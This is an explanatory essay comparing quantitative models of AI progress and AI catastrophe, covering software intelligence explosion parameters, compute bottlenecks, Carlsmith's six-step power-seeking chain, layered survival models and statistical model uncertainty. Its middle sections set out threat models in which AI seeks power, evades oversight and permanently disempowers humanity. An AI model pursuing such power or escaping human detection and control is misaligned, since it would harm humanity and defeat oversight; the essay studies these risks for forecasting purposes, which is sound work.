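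Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built their model on a different trend, the fall in the computation AI needs for the same performance. They adjusted this upward because software research also gives AI new abilities, and expressed the total as a gain in the number of parallel workers. Their central estimate of r, based on computer vision, was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This corresponds to a range for b from 2.8 down to 0.6, so the uncertainty about one parameter in this model is wide enough to cover both the AI 2027 model and its successor.

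The structural disagreement is about what kind of improvement drives the loop. A model that counts workers assumes that enough mediocre researchers can do the work of a brilliant one. The AI Futures Project considers workers a much less natural unit than research taste, and Ho and Whitfill note that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve little. But nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in intelligence is worth. If it is worth very many, r should be higher. If intelligence has grown more slowly than effective compute, measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

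*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models an explosion that requires AI to improve in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a company spreads the same computing power over more tasks and gains no extra labour. Each kind of improvement has its own returns, and an explosion needs both to be above 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations.

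Nearly half of the uncertainty about that outcome comes from the rate of efficiency progress. Explosions occur in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. These results seem to support measuring efficiency progress better, but the calculation ranks only the uncertainties that the model contains. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the total excludes uncertainty about whether experiments limit the loop.

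The AI Futures Model does include experiments, and it lets the company's computing power grow during the takeoff. Its b covers research taste alone, with no added chips and no further gains from automated coding, so takeoffs in the model are faster than b alone would imply. With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 version gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to artificial superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance of doing so within three. Lifland's own three-year estimate was higher, at 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds hardware or automates the wider economy.

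The loop ends when software approaches its physical limits, however small b is. Davidson and Houlden estimated those limits by asking people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range they simulated, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

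Kokotajlo trusted the AI Futures Model less on takeoff than on timelines. He wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the parameters, and that he did not expect much evidence within a year. He doubted, for example, the assumed link between short timelines and fast takeoffs. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower b than the AI 2027 model, twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo thought that if superhuman coders arrived late, takeoff might instead be extremely fast, because companies would have so many chips by then.

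### Whether AI labour can replace chips

AI researchers can think of experiments quickly, but they need computing power to run them. The constant elasticity of substitution function from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model shows how much this matters. For experiment compute K, research labour L and research output Y, it is

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight on compute is a, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ = 1, the function becomes Y = K^a · L^(1−a). The table shows research output relative to today's, with equal weights and compute held fixed.

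| Elasticity σ | ρ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 316 | No limit |

A hundredfold increase in labour multiplies output by ten at an elasticity of 1, but by less than two at 0.5. The last three rows are hard to tell apart at first but differ enormously later, much like the time-horizon curves.

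Epoch AI raised this as an objection to a software-only explosion. It cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that complementarity this strong would stop the loop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that economists have mostly measured these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. It adds that their data cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Economists also find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become abundant, and fast AI researchers might reorganise within weeks.

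Forethought also objects to the ceilings. At the manufacturing figure, even unlimited superintelligent labour could make AI progress no more than about five times as fast. The author's intuition, informed by conversations with AI researchers, is that any ceiling below ten is implausible, since superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. The ceiling also depends on the weights, which are just as uncertain. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is 1/a, where a is the weight on compute, so a weight of one half gives a ceiling of 2, two thirds gives 1.5, and one tenth gives 10.

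A stronger reply is that researchers need chips only to run experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so neither input stays fixed. Sceptics answer that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as frontier training runs. They argue that better algorithms make both more productive but don't increase the number of such experiments that fit into the budget. Forethought responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, while software progress did not slow. But the research workforce and training runs were growing fast over the same decade, so this record is weak evidence about a company whose computing power has stopped growing.

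Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so compute would limit an explosion only in its later stages. It estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute could increase at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the elasticity changes the condition for an explosion. Their result, rewritten in terms of r, is:

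- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1/(1 − a).
- If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI. The middle condition, where σ is 1, is also demanding. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two thirds of AI research spending goes on compute, which means r would have to be above 3, and all their central estimates are lower. Forethought judges the returns comfortably high enough when σ is 1, so agreeing on σ would not end the dispute.

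### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ from AI companies' behaviour. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. The more easily a company can substitute one for the other, the more it should have shifted towards computing power, so they could estimate the elasticity from the size of the shift. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that computing power is not a serious bottleneck.

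They then changed one assumption, replacing raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. The same 27 observations now gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

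| Check | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The gap between the two versions persists in every check. It is a clear case of structural uncertainty because the data are identical and the choice of input reverses the conclusion. The raw-compute version is less secure than its headline number implies, since a different way of calculating compute prices lowers its estimated elasticity below 1. There is also some evidence against its form. If it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not change the estimated elasticity, but the estimate changes completely.

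The other version has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, although they wanted to estimate the effect of changing it. They warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

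*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split, in which final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. Experiments would then have used nine times as much compute as final training runs, rather than a third as much, though the two sources may define the categories differently. An error in this ratio would bias Whitfill and Wu's elasticities unless it were constant.

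Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive, and later work has not narrowed the range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* samples elasticities evenly from 0 to 0.83, all below 1 and therefore unfavorable to an explosion, yet about half of its simulations produce one. In this model, elasticity measures how well research tasks substitute for one another, and fast automation can overcome a low value by shrinking the share of tasks that need people. Elasticity accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty in this model, but it largely determines the outcome in Whitfill and Wu's.

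Companies could produce better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, using AI labour to keep down the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill would also test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs work in large ones, because reliable small experiments would ease the compute bottleneck. A full test needs enough computing power for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

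### Measuring the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to get around the unknown elasticity by asking how much total research effort rises when AI improves. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress accelerates without more chips or people if the product of three numbers is above 1:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms)

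The assumed returns are about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The last number is about 6.5 on the scale used. The gain in research effort must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each point on the index.

The best available estimate is that each additional point raises AI's uplift on engineering tasks by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when estimates of uplift varied and did not clearly show any speed-up. Anthropic's staff have since put their own uplift at a factor of 4, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of 4 is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the gain for the latest models.

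The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of building an AI system, that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else roughly doubles the returns to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough for acceleration. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies have not published how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, so outsiders can't tell which correction is larger.

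## Why models of AI catastrophe turn the same beliefs into different risks

Two people who model AI catastrophe can agree on the probability of every event in their models and still arrive at risks of less than 1% and nearly 90%, because they disagree about which combinations of events are enough for a catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known model, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It covers AI that has advanced capabilities, makes plans and understands its strategic position. Carlsmith breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

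| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed AI seeks power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
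| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first estimated the risk at about 5% and later raised this to about 10%. When the foundation Open Philanthropy asked other researchers for their own estimates, the median was 9.15%, but individual estimates varied enormously, and a few reviewers were reluctant to accept his breakdown of the risk.

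The product of a chain like this can't exceed its smallest factor, which here is 40%, so one very low estimate makes the result low however high the others are. The chain also counts no risk from routes to disaster that skip a step, such as rapid technological or social upheaval that ends in catastrophe without any AI seeking power.

The later probabilities are hard to judge because the earlier steps can happen in many ways. Even if safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, a careful company may have built some and be using it for defence. In other cases, a smaller accident has already prompted a strong response, or dangerous AI appears too suddenly for anyone to respond. A forecaster who gives one number for the fourth step has to average over all these cases. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested splitting the third step into two questions: how likely it is that someone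 builds misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want), and how hard it is to build aligned AI.

### If survival is what needs several things to go right

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reversed the chain, treating catastrophe as the default, which people avoid only if several things all go right. Many companies and countries are working on powerful AI, and in his view a mistake by any of them could be fatal. To prevent that, someone would have to build aligned AI and then quickly use it to remove the danger from everyone else's AI.

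Soares attached no probabilities to this argument, but an example with made-up numbers shows how much it matters. Suppose six things could go wrong, each with an independent 30% probability.

| What is enough for catastrophe | Risk |
|---|---|
| All six go wrong | 0.07% |
| The six form three pairs, and both members of any pair go wrong | 25% |
| Any one goes wrong | 88% |

The gap depends on the failures being independent. If all six had a single cause, so that they always happened together or not at all, the risk would be 30% in every row. Conjunctive and disjunctive models therefore differ most when failures have separate causes.

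Rewording can't produce such a gap. If Carlsmith had written each step as something that goes right and subtracted each probability from one, the result would still have been 5.1%. Soares's arrangement gives a higher risk because he makes a different claim about the world, that a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe.

Whether people treat disaster as the default tends to depend on their views on other questions. Doing so makes sense if alignment is very hard, takeoff is fast and governments respond weakly. If there are many chances to notice and repair mistakes, a fixed list of conditions for survival is too demanding. Humanity has survived earlier dangers without meeting such a list, and several researchers think it could muddle through this one too.

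Some models mix the two arrangements. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) starts with the probability p₁ that transformative AI arrives and the probability p₂ that it then takes over. A takeover is harmless in this model if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. With p₃ for the chance that it is misaligned and p₄ for the chance that an aligned AI is not corrigible, the risk is

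p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With all four probabilities at 50%, the risk is 18.75%. If doom required all four events, the same numbers would give 6.25%.

### Letting the steps race

Comparing published models rarely isolates the effect of structure, because the modellers also choose different numbers. A pseudonymous health economist ran a cleaner test by putting the same survey answers through both a chain like Carlsmith's and a model in which events also take time.

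The economist objected that the chain models whether AI ever reaches the point of catastrophe, when it should model whether AI gets there before other major events. A pandemic, a nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government might come first. So might a solution to the alignment problem, after which AI would no longer be dangerous.

The new model therefore simulates which of three events happens first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, which requires all of Carlsmith's steps; the achievement of alignment; or any other catastrophe, including one that people cause by deliberately misusing AI. The economist fixed the probability of each step at its survey average so that only the structure could change the result. The simulation drew dates at random from individual answers and ran thousands of times, recording which event came first in each run.

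In the chain, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8%. In the race it was 6.7%, lower by about a third. (The write-up calls this an increase at one point, but its figures show a fall.)

The survey dates explain the result. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060. If those dates were certain, alignment would always arrive a few years too late. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment before catastrophe, including 65% of those who thought alignment was possible within a century. Only one respondent expected alignment before the invention of the AI. The race gives weight to futures in which alignment is difficult but arrives in time, which a chain without dates cannot represent.

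When AI arrives matters for the same reason. In the economist's model, moving its arrival from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI. Each year of delay added about 0.1% to the chance of a good future, though the economist doubted the model was good enough to support such a precise claim. If catastrophe follows soon after AI arrives, there is little time to solve alignment first, so the race model gives nearly the same answer as the chain model.

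The economist listed a number of faults in the new model:

- It treats alignment as a single event that removes all risk from out-of-control AI, although progress may come in stages and may only reduce the risk.
- It assumes that time is what alignment needs most, when the real limit could be money or expertise.
- It ignores the possibility that governments will react to the danger by changing how much they spend on alignment.
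- It forces events with dates into a decision tree, a format that suits them badly.
- It is much more complicated than Carlsmith's model, which leaves many of these matters open and so can't get them wrong.

Some survey questions were also ambiguous, and the economist assumed that respondents who gave no date for alignment thought it impossible. In an exploratory version, alignment also counted as solved if people invented a reliable test for misaligned AI before exposing any AI to high-stakes situations. This moved much more probability from catastrophe to alignment, so the 6.7% depends heavily on what counts as solving the problem.

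The test is good evidence that structure can change a risk estimate when the underlying beliefs stay the same. It is weaker evidence that the world is safer than the chain implies, because much of the probability that left the out-of-control AI category went to other disasters. The two calculations draw on the same survey, but only the race uses the respondents' dates, and deciding which quantities to include is itself a structural choice.

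### Where a headline figure of 1.6% came from

The same economist had earlier used the survey to study parameter uncertainty, keeping Carlsmith's structure fixed. That study's headline risk was 1.6%.

The survey had 42 respondents, all from online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The economist used a computer to generate 5,000 synthetic forecasts from their answers. Each forecast was the product of one randomly drawn answer to every question, so the answer for the first step might come from one person and the answer for the second from another. Slightly more than half of the synthetic forecasts gave a risk below 3%, but about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

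The economist summarised the 5,000 forecasts with a geometric average of their odds, which is very sensitive to forecasts close to zero. The ordinary average of the same forecasts is about 9.6%. In a later exchange with a critic, the economist also multiplied each respondent's own answers together instead of mixing answers from different respondents, which helps separate the effects.

| | Ordinary average | Geometric average of odds |
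|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The choice of average lowers the risk by a factor of 6 to 7.5, while mixing the answers lowers it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. Most of the difference between 17.3% and the headline figure therefore comes from the choice of average.

Mixing different forecasters' answers changes the result because people who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about the others. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying the steps gives overall risks of one in a million and 94%, with an ordinary average of 47%. If a computer builds synthetic forecasts by drawing each step from either forecaster at random, the ordinary average falls to 2.6%, because nearly every synthetic forecast includes some of the optimist's low numbers. The economist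 checked the correlations between the survey answers and thought them too weak to overturn the main finding, but agreed that a serious flaw was most likely to be found here.

The ordinary average is a better guide to how likely a catastrophe is. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, the overall probability must be at least 2.5%, which is already more than 1.6%. Forecasters have reasons to use geometric averages when they pool several people's considered views, but a synthetic forecast drawn from six sources doesn't represent any one person's considered view. The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers, rising to about 7% when the economist removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

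The economist cared more about the distribution than about any average. If the risk is probably very low but might be very high, it is worth investigating which, and a single figure of 10% hides that uncertainty. Answers about whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power best separated low-risk from high-risk forecasts. The objections to the 1.6% figure do not undermine this point.

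Critics also objected that multiplying six survey answers biases the risk estimate downward. Some respondents choose numbers near 50% because anything else feels overconfident, and some forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. One critic expected the same survey method to produce far higher risks with a disjunctive model, and thought those would probably be overestimates.

The economist had tested a shorter chain, merging six steps into four, and found that the geometric average hardly changed. But a model in which four steps must all go wrong is still conjunctive, so the test doesn't address the objection. The economist agreed that structure needed its own study but doubted that a disjunctive model would necessarily raise this particular risk. Such a model might, for instance, assign a higher probability to deliberate misuse and a lower one to AI escaping control.

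### Why uncertainty seemed to make the world safer

A team of modellers later built an interactive, graphical version of Carlsmith's model and found the same effect. As they increased the uncertainty about each of Carlsmith's probabilities, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. When they considered the reverse arrangement, in which people survive only if six problems are all solved in time, more uncertainty made catastrophe look more likely. The direction of the change therefore depended on the model's structure rather than on any new information about AI.

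The explanation lies in a standard identity for the average of a product:

E[xy] = E[x] · E[y] + cov(x, y)

If the uncertainties about two steps are independent, their covariance is zero, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Spreading out the possible values of each step without changing its average therefore leaves the average risk unchanged, though it moves the median.

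Suppose each of six steps has a probability of 60%. The product is 4.7%. If each probability is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, the average product is still 4.7%, but the median is 2.0%, because a few very high products raise the average. If the six steps are conditions for survival, the average risk is 95.3% in both cases, but the median is 98.0% in the second.

The economist borrowed the sampling method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans see no alien civilisations. The method suits that paper because the paper estimates the probability that there are no other civilisations, and spreading out the estimates raises that probability. The probability of an AI catastrophe, however, is an average over the possible levels of risk, so the low median is not a reason to lower it.

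The graphical model also lets users combine Carlsmith's chain with broader considerations, or outside views, using weights they choose. Users first enter their own probabilities for the six steps and decide how much weight to give each expert reviewer. They then judge how far several general arguments support or undermine the result. Humans displaced other species because they were more intelligent, which suggests that smarter AI could displace humans. On the other side, earlier predictions of human extinction have failed, forecasters have often overestimated new technologies, and people tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a disaster they have been warned about.

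The weights given to the chain and the outside view can matter as much as any step in the chain. Suppose the chain gives 5% and the outside view gives 30%. Their weighted average is about 11% if the chain gets three times the weight of the outside view, and 17.5% if they get equal weight. Workshop participants recommended equal weights, which would give the outside view more weight than the model's default did.

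The team thought that modellers should be uncertain about whether to treat survival or catastrophe as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. They proposed running a model of each kind and comparing them in detail, but their published version contains only Carlsmith's chain and the outside views. Its result therefore covers uncertainty about every number in the chain but leaves out most of the uncertainty about structure.

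### Layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a goal.

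They treat these as layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent doom. The probability of doom is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that each later layer fails given that the ones before it have failed. They look thousands of years ahead and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful choice as doom.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Doom |
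|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of failure is nine times the strong optimist's at each of the four layers, and multiplying these differences makes the pessimist's risk of doom 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. They point out that even someone who is 80% sure of a plateau needs at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to get the risk below 5%.

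Mathematically, this is a conjunctive model like Carlsmith's, because doom requires every layer to fail. But Carlsmith's chain counts an overlooked route to disaster as survival, while the layered model counts an overlooked route to survival as doom.

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) concludes that the layered approach gives an upper bound on the risk and the traditional approach a lower bound. His example of a neglected route to survival is a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He thinks adding a category for "everything else" doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined.

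Using both approaches also provides a check, because if the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 and the strong optimist's 0.01% over thousands of years fail this check, since the risk over the longer period can't be lower. But these are bounds only if the probabilities of the listed steps are right, and most forecasters disagree about those probabilities.

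In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away. They say the list may be incomplete but usually includes the friend's actual reason. The analogy is not very convincing, because people have seen many friends miss parties but have never seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman AI. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add a world of many competing AIs as a fifth way to survive.

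In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) questions the moderate optimist's even odds. A forecaster with no information might give each layer a 50% chance of working and arrive at a 6.25% risk of doom. But the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which only works if that AI is aligned. If half of the possible oversight methods depend on alignment, oversight has a 25% chance of working after alignment fails, instead of 50%. The risk then rises to 9.4%, an increase of half, although Grossi describes it as roughly a third. If some of the other methods depend on a successful ban, and only a third of all methods remain, the risk is 10.4%.

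Allowing for unknown ways to survive lowers the estimate. Adding a fifth layer for them, also at even odds, reduces the risk to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate possibilities, each at even odds, the risk falls to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for choosing a number for the unknown layer, or for giving an overall risk that doesn't depend on that number.

All of these figures assume that someone who knows nothing should assign even odds. They range from 0.4% to 10.4%, a factor of about 27, because that rule gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. Cappelen and colleagues ask forecasters to judge oversight on the assumption that alignment has already failed, so the point about oversight is less damaging to them than it looks. A forecaster who has done that carefully and still says 50% has no reason to change the number. The criticism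 applies to those who say 50% because they don't know.

Trying to use one layer can also affect another. Suppose an accident leads governments to restrict AI research and its funding disappears, but powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. Researchers would then understand it less well than if the work had continued, so the failed ban would have weakened oversight. Grossi sees a parallel in nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors. A forecaster could allow for this by lowering the probability that oversight works after a ban has failed. But that number would combine the effect of having tried a ban with the effect of not having one, and a government deciding whether to try a ban needs to know the two effects separately.

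## The view that the spread measures structural uncertainty

Whitfill and Wu's elasticity estimate and Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder both changed greatly when the modellers changed a model's form but not its data. The most direct reading of such results is that nobody knows which form is right, and that the gap between the models' answers is a fair estimate of how much that ignorance matters. Statisticians developed the argument for this reading decades ago, for other kinds of forecast.

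### Why one model's margin of error is too narrow

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, divides a statistical model into its structure and its parameters. Analysts routinely report their uncertainty about the parameters, but they often search the data for the structure that fits best and then calculate as though they had known it all along. Their stated margin of error is usually too small because another structure might have fitted nearly as well and given a different answer.

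In the published discussion of Draper's paper, the statistician David Spiegelhalter gave an extreme example. A British health authority had used a straight-line trend to forecast its 1995 gonorrhoea rate and got about −12 cases per 100,000 people, with a range from −28 to 3. The calculation may have been correct for a straight line, but nearly all of the range was impossible because a rate can't be negative.

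Draper's own main example had more serious consequences. In 1980, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast oil prices. They ran ten leading models under 12 scenarios, or sets of assumptions about inputs such as supply, demand and economic growth. Under the reference scenario, a plausible middle case, the models' average price for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and their spread implied a 90% range of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13. Governments and companies invested an estimated $500 billion worldwide based on forecasts like these.

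The range of $27 to $51 reflected disagreement between ten model structures, but only for one set of inputs, and it left out each model's forecasting error. When Draper included all 12 scenarios and an assumed error for each model, the 90% range widened to between $20 and $92. About 40% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, 40% from differences between models and 20% from the models' own errors.

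The ten models' forecasts also differed much more under unusual inputs than under familiar ones. Their variance was 64 in the reference scenario and averaged 363 over all the scenarios. About 70% of that average came from two scenarios, with a combined weight of only 8%, in which the oil exporters' cartel OPEC suddenly lost production capacity. Close agreement under familiar inputs can therefore be falsely reassuring. Including the disagreement between models widened and improved the forecast, but it still wasn't good, because it gave a price as low as $13 less than a 1% chance.

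The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger is closer to the problem of AI timelines, because estimating the risk required extrapolation. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold would damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The forecast temperature was 31°F, and no shuttle had flown below 53°F. Draper fitted six structures to the records of the 23 earlier flights. In one, temperature made no difference, and the data nearly ruled it out. The other five gave almost the same estimates at the temperatures of past launches, but at 31°F their average estimates of the chance of seal erosion in a joint ranged from 54% to 97%.

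An earlier analysis had used only one of the five structures and put the chance between 50% and 100%, with 90% confidence. Combining all five widened the interval to between 33% and 100% and more than doubled the variance. The extra uncertainty didn't change the sensible decision in this case, since the risk was unacceptable either way.

### Dividing the variance

The law of total variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If y is the date at which AI reaches a milestone and S is the structure of the model, then

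Var(y) = E[Var(y | S)] + Var(E[y | S])

The first term is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between their means. Draper proposed using the formula to check how much of a forecast's uncertainty comes from structure. A forecaster who relies on one model sets the second term to zero. Similarly, in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009) say that much of the uncertainty in health economics comes from the choice between plausible structures, but that modellers rarely account for it formally.

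Suppose three timeline models deserve equal weight. The numbers are made up.

| Model | Mean date | Standard deviation (years) | Variance within the model | Squared distance from the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2 | 4 | 21.8 |
| B | 2032 | 4 | 16 | 2.8 |
| C | 2040 | 8 | 64 | 40.1 |
| Average | 2033.7 | | 28 | 21.6 |

The total variance is 28 + 21.6 = 49.6, so the overall standard deviation is about 7 years. Structural uncertainty accounts for 21.6 of that variance, or about 44%.

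A forecaster who trusted only model A would be far too confident. If all three models' distributions are bell-shaped, model A's 90% interval extends about 3.3 years on either side of 2029, but that interval has only a 50% chance of containing the true date when the three models are combined.

The 43% measures only the differences between the models' mean dates. The models also differ in how uncertain the date is, and model C alone accounts for about three quarters of the within-model variance. Someone who picks the wrong structure can therefore get the wrong margin of error as well as the wrong date.

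### Experiments with many teams and one data set

Draper chose the six shuttle structures himself. Other researchers have measured how much independent experts disagree by giving many teams the same data and the same question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams examined whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. All used the same records of 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain. The teams expressed their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with very dark skin as for those with very light skin. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

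The full range exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates had very wide margins of error. Of the other 27 teams, 24 had estimates between 1.02 and 1.48. Still, anyone who commissioned one of the 29 teams at random would have had a 31% chance of being told that there was no significant effect.

Few of the differences had an obvious cause. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or age. Linear models gave somewhat lower estimates than logistic ones, with medians of 1.21 and 1.34, but the estimates varied widely among the logistic models too. Neither statistical expertise nor other analysts' ratings of each approach explained the variation. The team leaders' initial beliefs had a correlation of only 0.14 with their results. This is weak evidence against the idea that analysts find what they expect, since with 29 teams the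 true correlation could plausibly have been as high as 0.49.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues ran a larger experiment and tried to trace the differences to their sources (*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 2022). They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams had survey data from 31 countries. Each team submitted a plan before running its models, and everyone who finished became a co-author whatever the result, so nobody needed a striking finding.

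Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 models. About a quarter of the estimates showed a significant fall in support, 17% showed a significant rise, and slightly more than half showed neither. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. Teams supported the hypothesis in 23 of these, rejected it in 54, and concluded in 12 that the data could not test it.

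Breznau and colleagues then identified 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, including which countries to study and which statistical method to use. The identified design choices explained only 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results. Adding the researchers' expertise and beliefs still left 95.2% unexplained. Of the variance between teams, 82.4% remained unexplained.

Because the teams started from the same data, most of the variation must come from how they analyzed the data, but no short list of choices explains it. One reason may be that the effect of a choice depends on the other choices a team makes. The researchers looked for such combinations, but with so few teams they could test no more than seven at a time. Differences between AI timeline models can be easier to trace to particular choices, as the AI Futures Project found when it compared two versions of its own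 model.

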